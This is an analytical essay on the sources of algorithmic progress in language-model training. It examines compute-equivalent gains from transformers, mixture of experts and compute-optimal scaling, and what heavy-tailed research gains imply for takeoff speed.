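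Mixture of experts probably accounts for much of the saving in chip hours. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. That is 10.9 times as many, close to the ratio in chip hours. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, DeepSeek's run needed about an eleventh of the arithmetic because it used fewer parameters per token. It is still unclear why a model using 37 billion parameters per token could match one using 405 billion. Better data and better training may have contributed as much as mixture of experts did.

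The comparison is weak evidence about takeoff speed. It covers only one scale, so it can't show whether the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. DeepSeek was also matching a model that Meta had already released, so the saving is an example of catch-up progress. The 2.788 million hours cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to the design. Even the final run would have taken a thousand chips almost four months, so the research required substantial compute.

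### Testing the labels on small models

Sanderson and colleagues then checked the classification by training their own models with nanoGPT, a compact public reimplementation of GPT-2, on the OpenWebText dataset. In the first version of the study, the model had 8 layers and read passages of 512 tokens. Josephson's essay says this model had 165 million parameters, but the published settings imply about 50 million. The revised version reports models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

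Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The researchers added one method at a time to a baseline model and recorded the loss every 500 steps. To estimate the CEG, they looked for the step at which the modified model reached the loss that the baseline had after 25,000 or 50,000 steps. The table gives the results from the first version. Its last column is a recalculation that counts only steps.

| Method added | Final loss | Training time (minutes) | Published CEG | CEG from steps alone |
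|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.49 | 330 | – | – |
| Layer normalisation | 3.39 | 341 | 2.24–2.35 | 2.2–2.3 |
| Rotary embeddings | 3.44 | 355 | 1.42–1.54 | 1.3–1.4 |
| FlashAttention | 3.49 | 250 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.49 | 329 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| First three together | 3.34 | 290 | 3.03–3.14 | 3.5–3.6 |

The recalculation is necessary because the first version estimated compute incorrectly, multiplying the number of steps by the chip's utilisation (the share of its maximum speed at which it was working). A chip with higher utilisation finishes each step sooner, so the right calculation multiplies utilisation by time. By that measure, all six runs used the same amount of compute to within 1%, and the CEG is the ratio of steps. FlashAttention's apparent loss of efficiency disappears, as expected for a method that doesn't change what the model computes.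 The combined gain rises to about 3.5×, close to the revised version's figure of 3.48× for the smaller model.

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the experiment supported their labels. In the revised version, compute-dependent advances hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, while compute-independent advances helped both.

The revised results also include a trend in the opposite direction. The combined CEG of layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger, which was roughly twice the size. By the study's own rule, it should have stayed about the same. Developers of large models have kept using these three methods or close relatives, so the fall probably doesn't mean that the methods become useless at scale. More likely, short runs of small models are too noisy or too far from fully trained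 to show how a gain changes with scale. If so, the improvement in the compute-dependent advances between the same two sizes is weak evidence too.

Two of the compute-dependent results also seem inconsistent with the definition of CEG. At the larger size, both methods have a CEG below 1 but finish with a lower loss than the baseline. A model that finishes with a lower loss after the same number of steps must have reached the baseline's final loss earlier, so its CEG should be above 1 unless each step used more compute. The published values might instead refer to an earlier point in training, when the methods still had a higher loss than the baseline. In that case, whether a method helps or hurts depends on when in training the losses are compared, and a CEG slightly below 1 doesn't show that the method needs a larger model.

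The range of scales is also very narrow. A run of the 50-million-parameter model took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than 20,000 times less than the 10²³ FLOP above which mixture of experts showed its largest gains. Doubling the model's size closes little of that gap.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the first version in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Josephson's essay. He pointed out that the researchers had reported a proper test of only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention. The other results could at most confirm that three supposedly compute-independent methods work in small models. The researchers had left out mixture of experts because their model was too small. They had tried a simple version of sparse attention and got a CEG of about 0.5, but excluded it from the main results because they didn't trust the implementation.

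That last result would have been poor evidence of compute-dependence anyway. The OpenAI researchers had found gains from sparse attention in models of 59 million and 95 million parameters, about the size of those in this experiment. But those models read sequences of thousands of tokens, while the nanoGPT model read 512 at a time, so sparse attention had little computation to save.

The revised version partly answers this objection by testing more than one compute-dependent advance, at two model sizes instead of one.

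It doesn't answer Greenblatt's other main objection, which concerns multi-query attention itself. The method is meant to make text generation cheaper, but the researchers judged it by its effect on training loss. If it works as intended, its training CEG should be about 1, probably at any scale. By that measure it looks compute-independent, with almost no gain. To learn whether its real benefit grows with scale, the researchers would have had to time text generation in models of different sizes. Greenblatt thought even this was hardly necessary, since one can predict the saving in a large model from how much memory its keys and values take up.

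Greenblatt also objected that the transformer is well known to be a huge improvement even at very small scale, and that researchers first developed the largest advances in the study with little compute. The experiment doesn't measure the transformer's gain, because every model in it, including the baseline, is a transformer. The 2017 translation results support Greenblatt's claim about the transformer, and they contradict Josephson's statement that such advances often bring little or no benefit at small scale. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, since an advantage can be large in a small run and larger in a big one.

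## Why some gains grow with compute

Calling the transformer compute-dependent doesn't specify how quickly its advantage grows with compute. A gain that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute is compute-dependent, but so is one that rises by only 10%. After ten such increases, the first has grown about a thousandfold and the second less than threefold. Expressing the gain as a function of compute captures this difference, and scaling laws provide such a function.

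### The gain as a function of compute

For many methods, the reducible loss (the part of the loss above the minimum that no model can avoid) falls as a power of training compute C:

old method: reducible loss = P × C^(−a)

new method: reducible loss = Q × C^(−b)

P and Q set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how steeply it falls. Since the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old one, where f(C) is the CEG,

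Q × (C/f(C))^(−b) = P × C^(−a)

and solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b), where k = (P/Q)^(1/b)

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the CEG is k at every scale, so the advance is compute-independent. If b is larger than a, the CEG grows with compute as long as both curves hold. If b is smaller, the CEG shrinks, and a method that helps small models can hurt large ones. As an example, Forethought cites a paper reporting that data filtering improves performance when compute is low, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

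Exponents in real scaling laws are small, so modest differences between them have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 to the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading recurrent design before 2017, and 0.093 to the transformer. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a transformer. With these exponents, 1 − a/b is 0.28, so the transformer's CEG nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, much like the CEG of the student's invented method, which exactly doubled each time.

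### When compute stops growing

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the CEG of an existing advance grows by a factor of g^(1 − a/b) each year, even if nobody discovers anything new. If compute stays constant, g is 1 and the CEG doesn't change.

Forethought estimates how much past progress depended on growing compute by comparing two scenarios for 2017 to 2025, using figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, the total CEG reached 21,400×, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it reached 155×, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

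Fixed compute doesn't reduce the gain from a new advance, though. If a company with compute fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP finds a method with a steeper scaling curve, it immediately gets the full compute-equivalent gain for that scale. In a software intelligence explosion, old advances would stop contributing growth, but each new one would still deliver its full gain at the company's existing scale.

Readers disagreed about what the study implied. In the comments on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the study, one reader thought a software-only intelligence explosion now looked unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could know what a third would do. The equation describes advances that researchers have already found, not how often they find new ones, so it can't settle the disagreement.

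### Comparing methods at several scales

To find out which gains grow, Gundlach and colleagues, a group mostly at MIT, trained old and new methods side by side. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component of a model and measure the effect. The components were:

- the activation function, a simple nonlinear operation inside each layer
- the way the model marks the position of each token
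- normalisation
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments to the model changes during training
- the optimiser, the rule for making those adjustments

One study measured how much compute a small transformer needed to reach the same loss with and without each change. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. Normalisation and the optimiser mattered most, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. All the improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9× reduction. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements overlap. Some of them may solve the same problem, such as unstable training.

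Other advances were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from published work: 2× for mixture of experts, 1.68× for better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and at most 3× for better data. Multiplied together, these gains are about 10×. Gundlach and colleagues could therefore explain a total gain of less than 100× at small scale, far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

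They next trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 versions, and an LSTM. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. For each design, they subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

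The modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the changes that separate them look compute-independent. The same was true of transformers trained with two different optimisers. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The fitted exponents imply almost exactly this change. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times more compute with the transformer and 98 times more with the LSTM, so the gap should widen by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28. The same researchers trained both designs on the same data at several scales, so these results are much better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute than the published results Sanderson and colleagues had to rely on. They also confirm that the advantage was already large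 in very small models.

The larger numbers are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017 and estimated a gain of about 77×. They describe this as slightly above earlier estimates, citing 60× from Ho and colleagues and 20–50× from Sanderson and colleagues. These estimates offer little independent support for 77×. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7× that excludes 77×, and the 20–50× came from comparisons with compute-heavy ensembles.

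The extrapolated gain of an early transformer over the LSTM is 352× at 2023 compute. The developers of that transformer split their compute badly between model size and data, and correcting the split adds a separate gain.

### Splitting compute between model size and data

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Kaplan's recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models (*Whether small experiments predict gains at large scale*).

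Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law was correct, with separate terms for the loss due to limited parameters and the loss due to limited data. Then they worked out the loss of a developer who followed Kaplan's split, and how much compute the Chinchilla split would need to reach the same loss. Their constants give this comparison for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023:

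| Split | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | about 370 billion | 0.43 |

Most of the Kaplan model's reducible loss comes from training on too little data. With the Chinchilla split, a developer could reach the same reducible loss of 0.53 with 3.7 times less compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 3.7.

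Unlike the switch from LSTMs to transformers, this gain doesn't follow a simple power of compute. Their formula gives these values at other scales:

| Compute with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | CEG of switching to the Chinchilla split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two recommendations nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching between them there gains nothing. Above that, Kaplan's recommendation leaves models increasingly short of data, so the gain from switching rises. It rises only because the same error in dividing compute between parameters and data wastes a larger share of it at larger scales. The architecture and the exponents that relate loss to parameters and data stay the same. At very large scales, the shortage of data dominates, and the CEG approaches a power law, growing as about C^0.51.

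Developers may not have actually gained 3.7×, however. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what split the developers intended. If some developers never followed Kaplan's recommendation, they had less to gain from the correction.

Multiplying the separate gains gives the total:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Treated as growing with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer with Kaplan's split | 352× | Yes |
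| Kaplan's split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | No |
| Other changes since 2017 | about 1.3× | No |
| Total | 3,360× | |

Gundlach and colleagues report the total of 3,360×, and the 1.3× is what remains after dividing that total by the other three gains. Including their uncertain estimates for tokenisers and data would raise the total to about 17,000×. This is close to 22,000×, but that figure is also so uncertain that the match means little.

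By these figures, a company that adopted the transformer in 2017 but never trained a model with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP would have missed most of the progress recorded by 2023, even if it had adopted every new method on the day of publication. Correcting the split would have gained it almost nothing, and mixture of experts and the other changes would together have gained it about 2.6×. Better data and tokenisers might have added more.

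### One set of models, two growth rates

Since the gain depends on the method used for comparison, so does the yearly rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers. Each has the same design as the one before, but its developer trains it with more compute, following the trend among notable models. They compare the whole series with two older methods:

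- Measured against LSTMs, the CEG grows by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with every larger run.
- Measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the CEG is always 2, so it grows by 0% a year.

Nobody in this example invents anything after the first model, yet an analyst who used LSTMs as the baseline would report fast software progress every year. The 0% figure is the right one for judging whether the newest model has a better design than last year's.

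We can check the 63% with the equation. Compute for notable models grew by about 4.1× a year, so growth of 63% a year requires an exponent of 0.35. The fitted exponents make 1 − a/b equal to 0.28, which implies growth of only 48% a year. Part of the difference may arise because C in f(C) is the old method's compute, while the 4.1× is growth in the new models' compute. Using the new method's compute changes the exponent to b/a − 1, which is 0.39 and implies growth of 73% a year.

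Neither calculation gives 63%. The first version of the study, which had different extrapolations, also reports 63%, so the figure may be left over from that version. Over six years, 48% a year compounds to about 11×, 63% to about 19× and 73% to about 27×. The example works with any of these rates, but a forecaster who treated one as a measured rate of progress could be off by a factor of two or more.

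The 0% depends on another doubtful number, the gain from mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues approximated it as a constant 2× and left its scaling to future work. Forethought cites two studies of scaling laws in which the gain over dense transformers increases with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. They disagree about the size, since the larger estimate is for the smaller run, but both suggest that 2× is too low.

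A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argued that many comparisons underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models because they train these models on too little data. From another study, the commenter estimated a 3× gain when a model uses one-eighth of its experts for each token and a 6× gain when it uses one thirty-second. But these models need about three and six times as many training tokens per active parameter, respectively, as a dense transformer, so a comparison that uses the same ratio for both designs understates the gain. If the gain does grow with compute, the series of models in the example would also show some progress against dense transformers, though still without any new invention.

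### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the extrapolation extends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65,000 times as much. The LSTM extrapolation is even longer. If 352× is a multiple of the transformer's compute, an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it, tens of millions of times more than the largest LSTM in the study. Nobody knows whether an LSTM would keep improving at the same rate up to that scale. It might level off, which would make the transformer's advantage larger than estimated, or better training methods might have made it improve faster with compute.

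Small errors in the exponents also become large errors in the gain. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the gain grows by a factor of about 74 as the transformer's compute increases 65,000-fold. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.070, the factor would be 38, and if it were 0.075, only 14. The exponents also depend on the unavoidable loss subtracted from the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9, while the published estimates they cite range from 1.68 to 2.01.

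The study's revisions show how unstable the extrapolation is. The first version gave 725× for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers by 2023 and 6,930× for the total, both about twice the latest figures. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML still gives 6,930×. One change was to increase the largest LSTM from 11.2 million to 20.5 million parameters. The gaps measured at small scale widened slightly in the revision, but the gap extrapolated to 2023 roughly halved.

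The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues put the same effort into tuning each design's learning rate, and they turned off dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training) because this improved the LSTM's loss, from 6.5 to 5.9 in one small model. They also checked that one layer worked better than two at both ends of the size range. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and the study doesn't establish whether better settings would shrink the gap or change its slope. Better settings have shrunk a similar gap between optimisers. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study found only a small difference with the right settings.

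The models are also so small that it is doubtful how well their results extend to frontier models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table that represents each token as a list of numbers takes up about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters and about 13 million of the largest transformer's 29 million. Frontier models devote only a small share of their parameters to this table, so the LSTM curve in particular comes from models very unlike the ones it is supposed to predict. The transformer's exponent is more trustworthy, since another group that used the same tokeniser and similar data found values between 0.092 and 0.106.

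Hoffmann and colleagues, using different data and a different tokeniser, found a much steeper exponent of 0.154. The 3.7× figure for the Chinchilla split relies on their law, while the 352× figure relies on the flatter one. The total is the product of the two figures.

Earlier experiments disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. According to Gundlach and colleagues, several studies found little change across architectures or optimisers, and theorists often attribute the exponent mainly to the data. But a study of speech models found, as the new experiments did, that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also accepts that the gap grows with scale, and puts other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps another 10×, but most of this comes from Gundlach and colleagues. The claim that the transformer's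 gain grows with compute therefore has fairly good support, but the 352× figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

The study covers pre-training loss only up to 2023, so even a correct total would leave out later changes, such as the use of large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Usually, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. In the first version of the study, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by about 10.

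Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning of this kind is probably compute-dependent. A model that solves one problem in ten produces plenty of successes to reinforce, but a model too weak to solve any produces none. Small models also seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has measured a CEG function for this training, though, and the experiment would be hard to design because every earlier stage of training affects the result. Much of the value of reinforcement learning also probably lies in improving models at tasks unlike those they practised on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that improvement.

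## Whether progress comes from a few large advances

Josephson thinks the gains from AI research follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. In his view, most of the gains come from the transformer and a few related advances. If he is right, a company that automated its research might still wait a long time for the next big jump. Extra researchers should speed up progress more predictably if it comes mostly from a steady supply of small improvements.

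### Recomputing the 99%

Josephson doesn't show how he arrived at "perhaps ~99%", but the estimates that Sanderson and colleagues took from published results give a similar figure. The gains from their four compute-dependent advances multiply to between about 670× and 3,850×. The gains from the three compute-independent ones multiply to about 2.8×, with multi-query attention and FlashAttention each counted as 1×. At the low end of the range, the compute-dependent product is 99.6% of the sum of the two products (670 + 2.8).

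But adding multipliers makes little sense. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and researchers find a 10× advance and a 2× advance. If the 10× advance comes first, it saves $90 million and the 2× advance then saves $5 million. If the 2× advance comes first, it saves $50 million and the 10× advance then saves $45 million. The run costs $5 million either way, but the 10× advance gets 95% of the credit if it comes first and 47% if it comes second.

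Using logarithms, each advance gets the same share of the credit whichever came first. A 2× advance is one doubling of efficiency and a 10× advance is 3.3 doublings, so the 10× advance gets 77% of the credit. Doublings are also useful for studying takeoff, because capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute doubles.

In these units, the compute-dependent advances supplied 9.4 to 11.9 doublings and the compute-independent ones 1.5. The compute-dependent advances therefore still account for most of the progress, at 86–89%. But the compute-independent share of 11–14% is too large for a forecaster to ignore, though a share of 1% would be almost negligible.

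The compute-dependent share hardly changes if the individual estimates are too high. With 20× for the transformer, the 2.4× that the controlled experiment supports for sparse attention, and the 2.5× from DeepSeek's smaller mixture-of-experts model, the share is still 82%. It is much more sensitive to which advances are labeled compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues were unsure how strongly mixture of experts depends on compute, and moving it to the other group cuts the share to 60–63%. Also counting FlashAttention's 2–4× speedup, which is reasonable when the number of chips is fixed, lowers it to 51–59%.

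### Gains that don't multiply

All of these totals assume that the gains from separate advances multiply when a company adopts them all. This was nearly true in the smaller model that Sanderson and colleagues trained. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention separately gave gains of 1.84×, 1.87× and 1.06×, which multiply to 3.65×, and the three together gave 3.48×.

Gundlach and colleagues found much more overlap. They measured a 7.9× gain from all their changes together, against a predicted 21.7×, so a third of the expected doublings were lost. The changes made to the transformer since 2017 overlapped even more. Forethought, using the first version of the study, notes that these changes should have multiplied to 3.5× but gave only 1.3×, so about four-fifths of the doublings were lost. If small refinements often overlap like this, progress is more concentrated in the large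 advances than estimates of each change on its own suggest.

Gains can also combine to more than their product. If a model uses 50 units of compute on attention and 50 on everything else, a fivefold reduction in either cuts the total from 100 to 60, a gain of 1.67×. A fivefold reduction in both cuts the total to 20, a gain of 5×, whereas the product of the separate gains is 2.8×. Sparse attention and mixture of experts save compute in different parts of the network, so they might combine in this way.

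Some gains are also counted twice. The original transformer already used layer normalisation, so its 20–50× gain includes some of the benefit credited separately to layer normalisation, a compute-independent advance.

### How much the transformer supplied

Gundlach and colleagues calculated each change's share of their 3,360× total gain on a logarithmic scale. Two innovations account for 88%: the switch from LSTMs to early transformers (72%) and a better split between model size and data (16%). Mixture of experts accounts for 8.5%, and all the other changes since 2017 account for about 3%.

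The 88% falls inside the 86–89% recomputed from the Chicago estimates, but this is mostly a coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant gain, while Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent, and the better split isn't on the Chicago list at all. The two studies also give very different shares for the transformer itself, and a third study gives a much lower one:

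| Study | Total gain | Transformer's gain | Transformer's share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000× | 7.2× | 20% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, recomputed | 1,900–10,900× | 20–50× | 40–42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360× | 352× | 72% |

Part of the disagreement is over what to divide by. Ho and colleagues estimated total progress from a trend, so their total includes improvements that nobody has named. The other two totals contain only the advances that the researchers chose to include, and anything they left out makes the transformer's share look larger. Dividing the logarithm of 352 by that of 22,000 gives 59%. Similarly, if better data had supplied 12×, as in the experiment described in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and this had multiplied with the 3,360×, the transformer's share would fall to 55% and the share of the two innovations together to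 68%. (The 12× covers slightly different years and much smaller models, so this is only a rough guide.)

The 72% also applies only at 2023 compute levels. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress at about 20×. If mixture of experts and the minor changes still contributed a factor of 2.6 to that, the two compute-dependent innovations would account for 68% of the doublings instead of 88%.

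Errors in the extrapolation affect the total more than the shares. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With the other gains unchanged, the transformer's share would range only from 64% to 78%. They also varied the exponents without fixing any measured loss. The total then ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but the two innovations still accounted for most of the progress.

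Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in software progress after 2018, so they doubted that the transformer was the pivotal innovation and that later advances mattered less. If anything, progress was slightly faster, although they had too little data to detect modest changes. But the transformer's growing advantage would have kept measured progress going even if researchers had found little else, so the transformer could still account for a large share of that progress.

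Whichever share is right, the tail consists mostly of one advance. Josephson says that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team could find were the transformer and some of its derivatives. The historical record can therefore support the claim that a large advance dominated past progress, but it gives little idea of when the next will come, because a single event is very weak evidence about how often such events happen. If advances of this size arrive at random and at a constant average rate, one in eleven years is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from one every two years to one every 400 years.

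### Many small gains

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a less concentrated process. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", frequently of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2×, and "every once in a while" of about 10×. He presumably sees many gains that are never published. He guessed that the multipliers together came to about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× a year that his team had estimated in 2020.

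Josephson quotes the same three sizes to show how far the transformer exceeds ordinary gains. But which class contributes most also depends on how often each occurs, and Amodei gave no frequencies. The table shows two invented five-year histories, both of which amount to about 4× a year.

| Size of gain | History A: number found | History A: share of doublings | History B: number found | History B: share of doublings |
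|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 14 | 37% | 5 | 13% |
| 2× | 3 | 30% | 2 | 20% |
| 10× | 1 | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| Total gain | 1,027× | | 995× | |

In history A, the small gains together contribute more than the large one, although the company finds fewer than three small gains a year. In history B, two large gains supply two-thirds of the progress. An outsider who saw only the yearly rate could not tell these histories apart. It takes about 13 gains of 1.2× to equal one of 10×, so if the small gains multiply together, they contribute more whenever they are more than about 13 times as common as the large ones. If the small gains in history A overlapped enough to lose a third of their doublings, their share of the progress would drop to 28% and the large gain's share would rise to 38%.

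Several small gains can also look like one large gain from outside, and this may have happened with DeepSeek-V3. Amodei saw the model as an ordinary point on the existing trend. He reasoned that at 4× a year, a model as good as the American models of about a year earlier should cost three or four times less to train. He thought DeepSeek-V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would be normal. As a competitor, he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, and his essay argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Still, he credited DeepSeek with improvements in more than one part of the system.

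Amodei's account also includes some progress that isn't gradual. He separates the multipliers from changes in *what* developers scale up, such as the reinforcement learning that companies began using in 2024 to train models to reason. Forethought thinks this was probably the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years. It could be a second advance in the heavy tail, but studies of pre-training leave it out.

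### What the record leaves out

Any list of past advances favours large ones. Sanderson and colleagues chose methods that kept reappearing in successive model families, so their list would leave out a 1.1× improvement that one company used for a year, even if there were many like it. They acknowledge selection bias on a different question. They suggest that compute-dependent advances tend to involve attention, but add that this pattern may be spurious, produced by selection bias and the popularity of research on attention. The pattern isn't clean even in their own list, since mixture of experts normally replaces the feed-forward layers, a different part of the transformer.

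Small omissions could add up to a large gain. The 22,000× gain from the trend is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues found, and they say the gap may be partly due to a long tail of innovations missing from their analysis. About ten unrecorded gains of 1.2× each would close it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives some idea of how much minor changes contributed. Its oldest and newest training recipes both used ordinary dense transformers, so the 3.7× gain between them came from better optimisers, normalisation, activation functions, initialisation and similar changes. That is 1.24× a year, or roughly one of Amodei's small gains every year. The experiment can't show whether a few of those changes produced most of the gain, because each recipe combines many changes and the results are noisy. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, for instance, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored worse than the older GPT-2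 recipe.

Unpublished work could make progress look more or less concentrated in a few large advances, and nobody outside the companies can check which. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep a 10× advance secret, perhaps better ones than for a 1.2× advance. But if the unpublished work resembles Amodei's description, it contains many more small gains than large ones, and including it would probably make progress look less concentrated.

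Researchers are also likely to find large advances early, because a 10× gain is obvious even in a careless experiment, while random variation between two runs can hide a 1.2× gain. This weakens Josephson's argument in one respect, since it suggests that the largest advances need not be the hardest to find. It also makes past progress a poor guide to future progress, because researchers may already have found the large advances that were easy to spot. Automated researchers could run thousands of careful comparisons, so their biggest advantage might be in finding the small gains that people never had time to check.

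Compute-dependent advances become easier to spot as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100×, compared with 1,000× for a well-built one, so researchers would be unlikely to miss it. An advance that gives an enormous gain today may have given a smaller one when it was discovered, as the transformer probably did.

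### What a heavy tail means for the speed of research

Economists have modeled this kind of search to study economic growth. In 1997 Samuel Kortum treated each new idea as a random draw from a distribution of possible productivities, with the economy using the best idea drawn so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) builds on that model and proves a general result relating the best draw to the number of draws and the shape of the distribution's upper tail. The same mathematics applies to a company searching for a better training method.

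In a Pareto tail, the standard example of a heavy one, the chance that an idea's gain exceeds x is

P(gain > x) = x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, there are 25 gains of at least 2× for every gain of at least 10×. With α = 4, there are 625. After testing N ideas, a company should expect about N × x^(−α) of them to exceed x. The best idea lies roughly where this number equals 1, so

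best gain ≈ N^(1/α)

An exponential tail is much thinner. The chance that a gain exceeds x is e^(−x/s), where s sets the typical size, so by the same reasoning the best of N ideas gives a gain of about s × ln N. The table compares the two kinds of tail when a company tests 100 times as many ideas, with s = 1.

| Ideas tested | Best gain, Pareto with α = 2 | Best gain, Pareto with α = 4 | Best gain, exponential |
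|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 17.8 | 11.5 |
| Improvement | 10× | 3.2× | 1.7× |

Most real ideas don't work at all, but this doesn't affect the bottom row of the Pareto columns. If only one idea in a hundred has any chance of working, N is a hundred times smaller both before and after the increase, so the ratio stays the same.

A heavy tail makes extra testing more valuable, because the best idea in a larger sample can be far better than anything in a smaller one. If ideas were all about equally good, a company would soon have one close to the best available, and testing 100 times as many would barely help. The value of extra testing under a heavy tail is a little surprising, because people in this debate usually cite the rarity of large advances as a reason to expect slow progress.

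Doubling the best gain still requires four times as many tests in total when α = 2, and 16 times as many when α = 4. A company that tests ideas at a constant rate will wait longer and longer for each doubling. If the total number of tests grows by a constant percentage every year, a Pareto tail gives steady percentage growth, while an exponential tail adds only a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. This is why Kortum holds that growth needs a Pareto tail.

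Jones shows that exponential growth doesn't require a heavy tail if the number of draws grows combinatorially. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and n ingredients can form 2ⁿ combinations. With an exponential tail of scale s, the best of 2ⁿ draws is about s × n × ln 2, so it grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the value of the best idea does too. For AI research, the ingredients could be training methods that researchers already know. Thirty methods can form more than a billion combinations, so progress is unlikely to stop for lack of things to try.

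A random search also produces a history of rare jumps. If ideas are independent draws from any continuous distribution, the Nth idea has a 1/N chance of beating all the earlier ones. Raising the number of ideas tested from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore produces only about 4.6 new records on average, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. The tail determines how large the jumps are. With α = 2, the typical record improves on the last by a factor of 1.6, and 4.6 such steps give the 10× in the table. A history of a few big advances is therefore compatible with researchers testing enormous numbers of ideas, and isn't enough by itself to show that big advances require a rare kind of insight.

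None of these studies of AI progress estimates α. An estimate based on the public record would probably make the tail look heavier than it is, because lists of famous advances leave out most of the small ones.

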